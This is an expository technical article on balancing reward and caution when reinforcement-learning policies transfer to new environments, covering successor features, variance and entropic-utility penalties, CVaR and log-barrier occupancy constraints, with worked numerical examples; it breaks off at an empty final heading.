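# Balancing reward and caution when reinforcement learning policies move to new environments

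## Policies, transfer and the penalised objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. These agents play video games and control robots, and they often have to work in conditions that differ from those they trained in, as when a warehouse robot moves from a simulator to a real warehouse or a driving system is given a wider car. Reusing earlier learning in a new task, which researchers call *transfer*, saves a great deal of training, but behaviour that earned high reward in one place may do damage in another. One family of remedies lowers the score of a course of action according to how dangerous or unfamiliar it looks, and the agent uses the lowered scores to choose what to do.

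### States, rewards and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$ (for a robot, perhaps its position and speed), and the agent takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $p(s'|s,a)$. These probabilities are the *dynamics*. Each move also yields a numerical *reward*. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state.

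The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10 over an infinite run, and a single reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The dynamics are random, and sometimes the policy is too, so the return varies from run to run. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average return, called the *expected return*.

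To choose individual actions, the agent can use the *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. An agent that knows $Q^\pi$ can take the action with the highest value in each state, and a theorem of Richard Bellman's guarantees that this new policy does at least as well as $\pi$.

There is another way to describe a policy, which is to forget the order of events and record only where the time goes. This is the *occupancy measure*:

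$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the entries add up to 1, so $d(s,a)$ is a share of time. It is a share of *discounted* time, in which early steps weigh more than late ones. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the first step of a run carries 10% of the total and the eleventh about 3.5%. Expected return is then a weighted sum of rewards, with the occupancy measure supplying the weights:

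$$\mathbb{E}[G] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

An agent that spends 60% of its discounted time in cells with a reward of 1 per step, and the rest in cells with no reward, has an expected return of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

Papers scale the occupancy measure differently, which matters once a penalty is added. *SUAF* (Tang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the share-of-time version given above. *Cautious Reinforcement Learning via Distributional Risk in the Dual Domain* (Zhang, Bedi and colleagues, 2020) leaves out the factor $(1-\gamma)$, so the entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the return equals the sum of occupancy times reward.

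An agent can already choose actions using $Q$, so occupancy measures are useful mostly because they make the geometry simple. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that, in finite problems, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope whose corners come from deterministic policies. Any reward function is linear on this polytope, so finding the best policy is a linear program. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ then recovers the policy in every state the agent visits. In *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic and Scherf (2025) treat safety and exploration as nonlinear terms or constraints on the same space. Some of these keep the problem convex and therefore fairly easy, at least in theory. With a neural network, however, the map from the network's parameters to its occupancy measure is badly non-convex whatever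 the objective, so finding the best policy is no longer guaranteed.

### What changes between tasks

The task an agent trained on is the *source task*, and the new one is the *target task*. Two different things can change between them.

Sometimes only the reward changes, as when the robot has to take the parcel to a different room but the corridors and its motors stay the same. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) consider only this case and define a task as a reward function in a fixed environment. They give the example of a factory whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods change.

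In other cases the dynamics also change, so the same action has a different result. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) study agents that train in harmless sandbox environments and then face a longer pole to balance, a wider car, or a simulated running robot with a newly disabled joint. The agent's predictions are wrong in such a target task until it has gathered some experience there.

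*CAT* (El Hajj Chehade, Bedi and colleagues, 2024) motivates its cautious transfer method with a robot that learned to navigate a dry corridor and encounters rain when deployed. But the method assumes that source and target tasks share their dynamics, and a wet floor would presumably change how the wheels grip. The paper lists transfer between different dynamics as future work.

### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

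When only the reward changes, the agent can reuse nearly everything it has learned. Much of the work on cautious transfer builds on Barreto and colleagues' two-part method for doing this.

The starting assumption is that rewards are built from features. Each transition has a list of numbers $\phi$ describing what happened in it, and a task is a list of weights $w$ that prices those numbers, so the reward is $\phi \cdot w$. For a delivery robot the features might be parcels delivered and puddles crossed. While learning a source task, the agent estimates the expected discounted total of every feature under its policy. These totals are the *successor features*:

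$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\phi_0 + \gamma\phi_1 + \gamma^2\phi_2 + \dots\right]$$

The average is over runs that start with action $a$ in state $s$ and follow $\pi$ from then on. Since the weights are the same at every step, they come outside the sum, and $Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$. Suppose the robot's policy has successor features (3, 1) for some action, meaning discounted counts of three parcels and one puddle. Under reward weights (2, −1), the action scores 6 − 1 = 5. If management wants fewer wet parcels and changes the weights to (2, −4), the new score is 6 − 4 = 2, which takes one multiplication per feature and no retraining to compute.

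The second part, *generalised policy improvement*, deals with having several old policies on the shelf. Say a slower, drier policy has successor features (2, 0.2). It scores 3.8 under the first weights and 3.2 under the second, so the first policy is ahead on the old task and behind on the new one. In each state the agent scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score anywhere in the table:

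$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i Q^{\pi_i}(s,a)$$

The agent makes this choice again in every state, so it may follow one policy down a corridor and another around the corner. Barreto and colleagues proved that the result is never worse than the best of the stored policies and can be strictly better than all of them. Intuitively, the agent could always keep following the policy with the highest forecast return and collect that return, and choosing again at the next state can only help.

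That argument requires accurate action values. If the stored values are off by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which is $20\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. A companion theorem bounds the gap to the *optimal* policy of the new task. This bound grows with the distance between the new weights and the nearest old ones, so an agent should do well on tasks similar to one it has solved. The same multiplier of twenty applies, and the bound is more useful for showing which way performance will change than for predicting by how much.

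In one test, an agent collected objects in four simulated rooms through 250 tasks that differed in what each class of object was worth. Successor features with generalised policy improvement earned more than twice the average return of another method that reused old policies, which itself earned roughly twice the return of plain learning. In another test, a simulated two-jointed arm trained on four of twelve target positions and improved on the other eight as well.

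The method has limits even in the setting it was designed for. Someone must supply or learn the features, and *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a fixed set can miss something important about the environment. It also notes that successor features evaluate old policies quickly but do not directly produce the best policy for an arbitrary new reward. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) eases the first problem by extending the guarantees to tasks whose rewards the features cannot express exactly. Which features to learn remains an open question, which Tang and colleagues take up.

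Fixed dynamics are a harder condition to relax. Successor features are totals of what happens under particular dynamics, so if the floor becomes slippery, the stored (3, 1) may be wrong. Recent work still relies on this condition. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that all its tasks share the same dynamics, and *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) names fixed dynamics as a premise of the whole method.

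In *Robust Successor Features*, Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) try to handle changes in dynamics. They give the dynamics their own list of weights, alongside the reward weights, and extend the bound on lost return with terms for the mismatch between old and new dynamics. One of those terms is small if at least one stored task has both dynamics and reward weights close to the target's. Another is small only if *all* the stored tasks have dynamics similar to the target's. This second condition makes sense because the agent acts on the highest forecast in the whole library, so one badly outdated and overoptimistic forecast can determine the action.

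Their experiment used a three-by-four grid in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. After training on four combinations of slipperiness and step cost, the new method picked the optimal action in an average of 93.6% of states across the unseen combinations, compared with 86.7% for a standard method that had the same training data but no representation of the dynamics. A version trained on varying slipperiness alone reached 91.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from modelling the dynamics. However, the experimenters gave the agent the true slip probability at test time, which a robot on a wet floor would have to estimate.

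### Subtracting a penalty

In the same small grid, one of the end cells takes a point from the agent. When slipping is likely, the optimal policy takes a longer route to avoid that cell. It does so without an added penalty for risk, because the lost point is already part of the reward and so lowers the average.

So an agent that maximises expected return alone, a *risk-neutral* agent, is not necessarily reckless. It goes wrong when the reward leaves the danger out, as it easily may when the designers wrote the reward before anyone knew where the agent would work. An average can also hide a rare disaster behind many good runs, and in a new environment the agent may be averaging over forecasts that it has no business trusting. The common remedy is to subtract a penalty:

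$$\max_\pi\ \ \mathbb{E}[G] - c\,\rho(d^\pi)$$

Here $\rho$ is the *caution function*, which maps a policy's occupancy measure to a number, and $c$ is the *caution weight*, which sets how much return the agent gives up to make that number smaller. Setting $c = 0$ gives the risk-neutral agent. Zhang, Bedi and colleagues introduced the formula for learning a single task. El Hajj Chehade and colleagues extended it to transfer by replacing $Q$ with $Q - c\rho$ in generalised policy improvement. Other authors write the weight as $\beta$ or $\lambda$. Some penalties in the literature have no neat formula in terms of occupancy, but they all serve the same purpose as $\rho$.

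A penalty may measure any of four things:

- The spread of returns. Two policies may average 10, one by earning 10 every time and the other by earning 20 or nothing. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, penalise variance in this sense.
- Time in dangerous places, meaning the share of discounted time that a policy spends in states someone has marked as bad.
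- Unfamiliar dynamics. The agent has too little experience to say where its action will lead. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, the kind that more data would reduce, as opposed to plain chance in the environment.
- Unknown rewards. The agent may know exactly where it will end up and still not know what being there is worth, as when the new building contains a kind of object that never appeared in training.

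Using the single word "risk" for both a wide spread of outcomes and unfamiliarity obscures how often one occurs without the other. For example, a slot machine with published odds has a wide spread of outcomes, but nothing about it is unfamiliar.

### A known cliff and an unseen floor

Confusing danger with unfamiliarity is the mistake most likely to cause trouble in transfer. A robot that has driven off the same cliff ten thousand times in simulation can predict the fall almost perfectly, so at the edge a penalty on epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, while a penalty on time in marked danger cells is large. If the same robot has trained only on grey floors and then encounters a safe floor of green tiles, the uncertainty penalty may be large because nothing like the tiles appeared in its model's training data, but the danger penalty is zero.

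Neither penalty can replace the other. With only the uncertainty penalty, the robot may go over the cliff, if the reward doesn't discourage it, and refuse to cross the tiles. With only the danger labels, it does well in both cases, but only because the tiles happened to be harmless. If they had covered an unmarked pit, the labels would not have helped.

In work on robot safety, *SafeAdapt* (2026) divides states into safe and unsafe from the outset, which suits a known hazard such as a cliff. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, also want to protect against unseen hazards, so they use the epistemic uncertainty of the robot's learned model as a proxy. This is reasonable because a robot cannot recognise a kind of hazard it has never met, but it also makes the robot avoid some unfamiliar but harmless floors.

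Zhang, Cheung and colleagues combine transfer with a penalised objective. In sandbox environments, their agent learns how states follow one another and which states count as catastrophic. It uses an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same problem whose disagreement indicates uncertainty. In the target environment, it scores a plan by predicted reward minus $\lambda$ times the predicted chance of catastrophe. Uncertainty about the dynamics therefore lowers the score only if some of the plausible futures end in catastrophe. If every network predicts a safe crossing of the green tiles, the plan receives no penalty, even if the networks disagree about the exact path. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with earlier work that kept an agent close to its training data, since their agent may enter unfamiliar territory as long as it is careful there. The method depends on the sandbox having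 contained labelled examples of the relevant kind of catastrophe.

### The two-route example

In a simple example of the penalised objective, a robot can reach its goal by two routes. On the short route, its expected return is 10 and it spends 20% of its discounted time in cells marked as dangerous. On the long route, these figures are 7 and 2%. The reward does not account for the danger.

The simplest caution function is the danger share itself, which is linear in the occupancy measure. The scores are then

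$$\text{short: } 10 - 0.20\,c \qquad\qquad \text{long: } 7 - 0.02\,c$$

A risk-neutral robot takes the short route. At $c = 10$ it still does, because the short route scores 8 and the long route 6.8. At $c = 20$ the long route scores higher, with 6.6 against 6. The robot switches when the penalty avoided, $0.18c$, equals the 3 points of return lost, which happens at $c = 3/0.18$, or about 16.7. The long route gives up a sixth of a point of return for each percentage point of danger avoided, and $c/100$ is the most the robot will give up. With only these two routes available, its behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold rather than gradually as $c$ rises.

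The switch comes at 16.7 only if the occupancy measure includes the factor $(1-\gamma)$. Without that factor, and with $\gamma = 0.9$, the danger totals are 2 and 0.2 instead of 0.20 and 0.02, and the switch comes at about 1.67. A caution weight copied from one paper into another's code can therefore be wrong by a factor of ten without causing a visible error.

A linear penalty can also be written as a change to the reward. Subtracting $c$ times the danger share from the return gives exactly the same scores as subtracting $(1-\gamma)c$ from the reward at every step in a danger cell. At the switching point, this is 1.67 per step. A robot with successor features could treat "in a danger cell" as one more feature and give it a negative weight, just as the delivery robot did with puddles. If a penalty is not linear in occupancy, as with variance, no single reward function gives the same scores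 for every policy.

These calculations assume that the 20% and 2% figures hold in the target task, which they do if only the reward has changed. Suppose instead that the floor is now slippery and the short route spends 40% of its discounted time in danger, while the returns and the long route's 2% stay the same. A robot with $c = 12$ that uses the old figures scores the short route at 7.6 and the long one at 6.76, so it takes the short route. With the correct figure, the short route scores 5.2. Any caution weight above about 7.9 favours the long route on the new floor, so the robot's weight was high enough, and it chose the dangerous route because its estimate of the danger was out of date.

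## Penalties on the spread of returns

The robot in the two-route example received a penalty for time spent in cells that someone had marked as dangerous. A penalty on spread needs no marked cells. It treats a policy as risky if its return varies a lot from run to run, which is roughly what an investor means by risk.

### Entropic utility

Gimelfarb and colleagues, who brought this idea to successor features, start from the *entropic utility* of the return $G$:

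$$U_\beta[G] = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right]$$

The formula averages an exponential of the return over runs, and the logarithm turns the result back into units of return. *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria* (2023) credits the first studies of it to Howard and Matheson in 1972 and Jaquette in 1976, long before deep learning.

The link to variance comes from expanding the formula for small $\beta$. The exponential is roughly $1 + \beta G + \beta^2G^2/2$, and $\log(1+x)$ is roughly $x - x^2/2$. Taking the average, then the logarithm, and keeping terms up to $\beta^2$ gives

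$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta G}\right] \approx \beta\,\mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta^2}{2}\left(\mathbb{E}[G^2] - \mathbb{E}[G]^2\right)$$

The bracket is the variance, so dividing by $\beta$ leaves

$$U_\beta[G] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

The agent is risk-averse when $\beta$ is negative, because variance then lowers the score. It is risk-seeking when $\beta$ is positive and becomes risk-neutral as $\beta$ goes to zero. The same is true of the exact formula, where a negative $\beta$ makes the exponential largest for the worst runs, so they dominate the average. In the penalised objective, the caution function is the variance of the return and the caution weight is $c = -\beta/2$.

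The sign is a convention, and *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) uses the opposite one. Notation can also vary within a paper. The pseudocode in Gimelfarb and colleagues' supplement subtracts $\beta$ times the variance and omits the factor of one half, so it's worth checking the code before reusing a published value.

Suppose one lottery pays 10 every time, and another pays 22 or nothing on a coin toss. The coin toss has a mean of 11 and a variance of 121. A risk-neutral agent takes the coin toss because its mean is higher. The variance formula scores it at $11 + 60.5\beta$, so an agent using that formula prefers the sure 10 once $\beta$ falls below about −0.017. At $\beta = -0.1$ the coin toss scores 4.95. Its exact entropic utility is 5.88, so the approximation is somewhat low but leads to the same choice.

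The approximation fails at $\beta = -1$. The lottery's exact utility is 0.69, but the variance formula gives −49.5, even though the lottery cannot pay less than zero. An agent using the formula would choose a certain loss of 40 over a free ticket. The approximation is accurate only when $\beta$ times the typical swing in the return is small.

A change of units can cause the same problem. Counting rewards in cents instead of dollars multiplies the mean by 100 and the variance by 10,000, so $\beta$ must shrink by a factor of 100 to keep the agent's choices the same. *An Alternative to Variance* (2023) criticizes variance penalties for this sensitivity and because they can hinder learning. It proposes replacing variance with the Gini deviation, which is half the average gap between the returns of two independent runs, so it scales in proportion to the rewards.

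Researchers accept the exponential because it turns sums into products: $e^{\beta(r+G')} = e^{\beta r}\,e^{\beta G'}$. An agent can therefore compute entropic utility one step at a time, working backwards, much as it computes an ordinary action value. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) explains that, as a result, some policy is optimal both from the start and from every later point. Most other risk measures lack this property. It matters for generalised policy improvement because the agent chooses again at every step and shouldn't keep changing its plan.

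Discounting shrinks both later rewards and their variation, which has the same effect as moving $\beta$ towards zero. An exact method would have the agent track how much discounting has accumulated. Gimelfarb and colleagues leave this out to keep learning manageable, and accept an error that a better neural network would not remove.

### Scoring the spread on a new task

Ordinary successor features record only the *average* total of each feature. Risk-aware successor features add a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much each total varies between runs and how the totals vary together. If the new task has reward weights $w$, the score of an action under a stored policy is

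$$\tilde{Q}_\beta(s,a) = \psi(s,a)\cdot w + \frac{\beta}{2}\, w^\top \Sigma(s,a)\, w$$

Neither $\psi$ nor $\Sigma$ depends on $w$, so scoring on a new task is still instant.

The delivery robot's policy from the earlier example averages three parcels and one puddle. Suppose the parcel total has a variance of 1, the puddle total has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1 because long rounds bring more of both. Under reward weights (2, −1), the variance of the return is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2, and setting $\beta = -0.2$ lowers the score from 5 to 4.8. Under the weights (2, −4), the variance is 4 − 16 + 32 = 20, and the same $\beta$ lowers the score from 2 to 0. The larger puddle penalty lowers the policy's average return and makes the return less predictable.

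The agent learns $\Sigma$ by multiplying its prediction errors for the features together and treating the products as rewards. This works in small problems with lookup tables but works badly with neural networks, because errors in $\psi$ cause errors in $\Sigma$. For their robot-arm experiment, Gimelfarb and colleagues had a network learn a histogram of each feature's total and computed the variances from the histograms, ignoring covariances. For the delivery robot, ignoring covariances would raise the estimated variance under the second weights from 20 to 36 and lower the score to −1.6. It can also make a policy look safer than it is, if two features have weights of the same sign and tend to rise together.

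Two theorems support the method, and both assume that the tasks share their dynamics and have bounded rewards. The improvement theorem applies to any set of deterministic stored policies. If the agent knows each policy's entropic utility on the new task to within $\epsilon$, switching among them gives a utility at least as high as the best stored policy's, minus $2\epsilon$ for each remaining step.

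The near-optimality theorem also requires each stored policy to be optimal, in the risk-averse sense, for its own source task. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference in reward, over all possible transitions, between the target task and the most similar source task. The agent's utility then falls short of the best possible by at most $2(\delta+\epsilon)$ per remaining step. This bound is loose, since a difference of 0.1 in the value of one object allows a gap of 40 in a 200-step run. The four-room test described below has 18 objects worth at most 1 each and a goal worth 1, so no run can earn more than 19. The discounted version of the bound gives a gap of 4 for the same difference at $\gamma = 0.95$.

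Both theorems concern the exact entropic utility, and their proofs use the fact that a lottery which always pays at least as much as another never scores lower. The variance formula lacks this property, as the free ticket showed. Gimelfarb and colleagues deal with this by counting the terms they dropped as part of $\epsilon$. This is legitimate, but for the coin toss at $\beta = -1$ those terms come to about 50 points, which makes the guarantee very weak.

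### Traps in a grid and in four rooms

A small example in the same paper shows why storing cautious policies and then combining them in the ordinary way isn't enough. An agent crosses a five-by-five grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 20 at the goal. One time in five, the environment replaces its chosen move with a random one. The grid contains two types of trap, and falling into either ends the run. In one source task both types carry a 20-point penalty, in the other neither does, and in the target task only the first type does.

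The two stored policies were each optimal for their own task at $\beta = -0.1$. The experimenters combined them once by scoring them with $\beta = -0.1$ and once by scoring them on expected return alone, and ran each combination 5,000 times. Risk-averse scoring produced the best risk-averse route for the target task. Scoring by expected return alone did not, even though both stored policies were risk-averse, so the penalty has to be in the scores the agent uses on the new task. Researchers disagree about whether the stored policies should also be cautious.

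The larger test adds trap cells to Barreto and colleagues' four-room task, here a 13-by-13 grid. The values of the three classes of object change at random between −1 and 1 every 20,000 steps, over 128 tasks. Each step the agent spends on a trap cell has a 5% chance of setting off the trap, which subtracts 2 points and ends the run.

A single step on a trap therefore reduces reward by 0.1 on average, not counting any reward lost from the rest of the run. The variance of this reduction is 0.19. At $\beta = -2$, the setting in the main experiment, the variance formula adds a penalty of 0.19, which nearly triples the total reduction to 0.29. Some objects that were worth a detour onto a trap without this penalty may not be worth it with the penalty.

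The agent behaved much as this arithmetic suggests. Averaged over 30 independent runs, it generally earned less reward than the risk-neutral agent with successor features because it skipped the objects near the traps. Its failures per task gradually declined over the sequence, while the risk-neutral agent's rose slightly. It earned far more than both versions of an older policy-reuse method, with and without a penalty for volatility, and failed slightly less often than the version with the penalty.

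When the experimenters then changed $\beta$ from 0 to −4, the agent with successor features lost about 25% of its total reward. The same change in the older method's caution setting reduced that method's total reward by about 75%. When $\beta$ was −1 or lower, failures accumulated more and more slowly as the tasks went on. On 27 new combinations of object values, with no further training, the agent at $\beta = -2$ almost always avoided the dangerous objects, while the risk-neutral agent often didn't.

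These are good results for a method that scores a new task instantly, but they come from an environment in which every danger has a random outcome, the case where variance penalties work best.

### Certain harm and uncertain luck

In *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) gave the traps in the four rooms a fixed penalty of 0.1 per step, the same average as before. A fixed penalty has no variance, so the extra penalty on variance disappears and the total penalty for a step on a trap falls from 0.29 back to 0.1. In their experiment, the risk-aware agent at the same setting no longer avoided the unsafe objects, even though they were about as harmful on average as before.

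Chehade, Bedi and colleagues (2024) state the objection in general form in *TRAM*, a revised version of the *CAT* paper. If both the environment and the policy are deterministic, every run earns the same return and the variance is zero, even if the robot crosses a hazard each time. In their gridworlds, variance-based transfer failed to avoid danger zones. In a continuous navigation task with a barrier that appeared only at deployment, it reduced collisions only modestly. Those hazards had little to do with the spread of returns, so the tests suited the method proposed in *TRAM*, but such hazards are common, as when a robot scrapes a wall on every trip.

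A variance penalty also penalises unusually high returns. In another variant of the four rooms, Feng and colleagues added objects that give a reward only 5% of the time and nothing otherwise. The risk-aware agent avoided them. Suppose such an object gives a reward of 2. It has the same variance as the original trap, and at $\beta = -2$ its score is 0.1 − 0.19 = −0.09, so the agent would avoid it even though the object can never give a negative reward.

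This second objection applies more to the variance formula than to entropic utility. The table shows the score for one step of each kind at $\beta = -2$. The "downside only" column replaces the variance with the semi-variance, which *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (2025) defines by counting squared deviations only for outcomes below the mean.

| Outcome of one step | Mean | Mean minus variance | Downside only | Exact entropic utility |
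|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 2 with a 5% chance | −0.10 | −0.29 | −0.28 | −0.65 |
| Lose 0.1 for certain | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Win 2 with a 5% chance | 0.10 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The exact utility keeps the lucky object's score positive and penalizes the trap more than twice as heavily as the variance formula does. Gimelfarb and colleagues considered using it, but with a negative $\beta$ the exponentials become too large or too small for a computer to handle reliably. Adding further terms to the approximation would distinguish bad luck from good, but those terms are much harder to compute for a new $w$, so scoring would no longer be instant.

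None of the alternatives helps with the certain loss in the middle row, because a measure of spread gives no extra penalty to harm that always happens. The designers would have to account for that harm fully in the reward or use another kind of penalty.

One argument for penalizing variance is that it requires no list of dangers. Nobody had to tell the four-room agent which cells were traps or limit its time in them. The agent learned this from occasional penalties, and the covariance matrix carried that experience into tasks with new rewards. When the traps were probabilistic, as in the original experiment, Feng and colleagues found that their own method, which uses an explicit safety constraint, was about as safe as the variance-based one.

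The reply is weaker than it sounds, though. In the original four-room experiment, one of the features given to the agent switched on whenever a trap went off, and its weight in the reward was −2. The agent needed no map of the dangers, but someone had already decided what counted as a failure and how large the penalty should be. The matrix also reflects only the kinds of randomness that the agent met in training, so a hazard the agent has never encountered adds nothing to the estimated variance.

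### Looking only at the tail

Many safety engineers care less about spread than about the worst cases. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, write it in a form that suits optimisation:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[G] = \sup_t\left\{\,t - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(t-G)_+\right]\right\}$$

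The subscript plus sign means that only shortfalls below $t$ count. At $\alpha = 0.05$, stepping on a probabilistic trap scores −2 and the lucky object scores 0. The rare loss therefore counts in full, and the size of the rare win has no effect.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of runs, is hard to combine with transfer using successor features. The mean and covariance matrix of the accumulated features are enough to compute the variance of the return for any reward weights $w$, but they don't determine a percentile, and CVaR has no expansion like the one that produced the variance formula. Gimelfarb and colleagues left the use of CVaR for future work. The current state is also not enough to choose an action under CVaR, because whether losing 2 more points puts a run among the worst 5% depends on how much the agent has already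 earned.

The standard remedy adds a running number to the state, which creates new problems, such as rewards that arrive only rarely during learning. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, found a formulation with a reward at every step and proved that learning converges. It still needs the enlarged state and solves one task at a time, as is typical of recent work on tail risk. In work on transfer, Chehade and colleagues still use the 2021 risk-aware successor features as their main comparison for variance.

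The occupancy measure doesn't capture how the time spent in each state varies between runs. For example, two buildings might each have one room that gives a reward of 1 per step and one that gives no reward. In the first building, a coin toss at the start decides which room the robot stays in for the whole run. In the second, a new coin toss picks the room at every step. The occupancy measure is the same in both buildings, because the robot spends half its time in each room on average, and the expected return at $\gamma = 0.9$ is 5 in both. But the variance of the return is 25 in the first building and about 1.3 in the second.

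*A Distributional Analogue to the Successor Representation* (Wiltzer, Farebrother and colleagues, 2024) therefore learns a distribution of occupancy measures, one for each way a run might go. In the first building, it would contain two equally likely cases, all time in the room with the reward or all time in the other. For any new deterministic reward function, the agent can turn this into a distribution of returns and compute the CVaR without further training. In a windy gridworld, the method correctly ranked two policies on rewards it had not trained on. For one reward function, its estimates showed that one policy had the higher mean return and the other had the higher average return over the worst 40% of runs.

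This largely solves the scoring problem for complete policies. Switching between policies at every step is harder, because the choice that at the start is best for the tail may not be best halfway through, and the improvement theorem for entropic utility doesn't apply here.

Lee and colleagues avoid the time-related difficulty by applying CVaR to the reward of a single step, drawn from the occupancy measure, instead of to the return of a whole run. For a fixed $t$, the problem then becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a modified reward. However, this risk measure gives the two buildings the same score, even though the robot in the first building gets a return of zero in half its runs.

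## Penalties on where the agent spends its time

Zhang, Bedi and colleagues propose a penalty on the occupancy measure, which describes where the agent spends its time. This penalty can also count harm that happens on every run, such as a robot scraping the same wall. To define the penalty, the designers might mark the cells beside the wall or record how a careful driver moves through the building.

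### Choosing the occupancy measure directly

An agent normally looks for a policy, and the occupancy measure follows from it. Zhang and colleagues work in the opposite direction. They treat the time spent in each state-action pair as the unknown, find the best allocation of time, and derive the policy from that. Their variable is $\lambda = d/(1-\gamma)$, whose entries are discounted visit counts. (The caution weight is $c$ throughout this section.)

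Only some allocations are possible, since a robot cannot spend time in the loading bay without driving there. For every state $s'$, the visits have to balance:

$$\sum_a \lambda(s',a) = \xi(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)$$

The left side is the number of discounted visits to $s'$. On the right, $\xi(s')$ is the probability that a run starts there, and the sum counts arrivals from other states and from $s'$ itself, discounted by one step. A robot that starts in a room and never leaves makes 10 discounted visits to it at $\gamma = 0.9$, which satisfies the equation because 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10. Milosevic and Scherf explain that linear constraints like this describe the whole polytope of achievable occupancy measures.

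The risk-neutral linear program maximises expected return, written $\langle\lambda, r\rangle$, under these constraints. The cautious version keeps the constraints and subtracts the penalty:

$$\max_\lambda\ \langle\lambda, r\rangle - c\,\rho(\lambda)$$

Dividing each entry of $\lambda$ by the total for its state gives the policy. If $\lambda$ is 3 for turning left at a junction and 1 for turning right, the robot turns left 75% of the time.

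The optimal policy may have to be random. A linear objective always has an optimum at a corner of the polytope, which corresponds to a deterministic policy, but a curved penalty can move the optimum away from the corners. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, prove this with a problem that has one state and two actions. The objective rewards using both actions evenly, so the only optimal policy chooses each action half the time.

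The problem stays tractable if $\rho$ is convex, meaning that the penalty for a mix of two occupancy measures is never higher than the same mix of their penalties. The objective then has no local peaks lower than the best one, where an algorithm that keeps improving its score could get stuck. Because Zhang and colleagues choose the whole allocation at once, they also avoid the changes of plan that measures such as CVaR can cause partway through a run. However, the robot's choices do not depend on how much danger it has already faced in the current run.

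### A barrier around the danger zone

Suppose the designers want the robot to spend less than a share $\delta$ of its discounted time in marked cells. If $x$ is the actual share, the *log barrier* is

$$\rho = -\log(\delta - x)$$

El Hajj Chehade and colleagues write the penalty this way. Zhang and colleagues use an equivalent formula for the time spent in a safe set. The penalty rises slowly while $x$ is small and grows without limit as $x$ approaches $\delta$.

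In the two-route example, the short and long routes have returns of 10 and 7 and danger shares of 0.20 and 0.02. With $\delta = 0.25$, the penalties are 3.00 and 1.47. The long route returns 3 points less but lowers the penalty by 1.53, so the robot switches to it at a weight $c$ of about 2.0. With $\delta = 0.5$, the penalties are 1.20 and 0.73, and the robot switches at about 6.4. It needs a larger weight because both routes are now well inside the limit and their penalties differ by less.

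These thresholds assume the robot commits to one route. If it can choose randomly at the fork, its behaviour changes gradually as $c$ changes. With $\delta = 0.25$, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a best danger share of $0.25 - 0.06c$ for any $c$ between about 0.83 and 3.83. At $c = 2$, the robot should take the short route 61% of the time. That mixture scores 4.59, while the short route alone scores 4.01 and the long route alone scores 4.06.

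The barrier is undefined once $x$ reaches $\delta$, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. With $\delta = 0.20$, the short route has no score, whatever the value of $c$. Any positive weight therefore enforces the limit, and the size of the weight determines how far inside it the robot stays. The missing scores make learning awkward, since an agent that starts with a bad policy has no score to improve on.

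Lin and colleagues include a softer penalty, which squares the amount by which the time in a state exceeds its limit. It is defined everywhere, but it penalizes small violations only lightly. With a limit of 0.10 on the danger share, the short route exceeds the limit by 0.10, which squares to 0.01, so $c$ must reach 300 before the robot prefers the long route.

### Other caution functions

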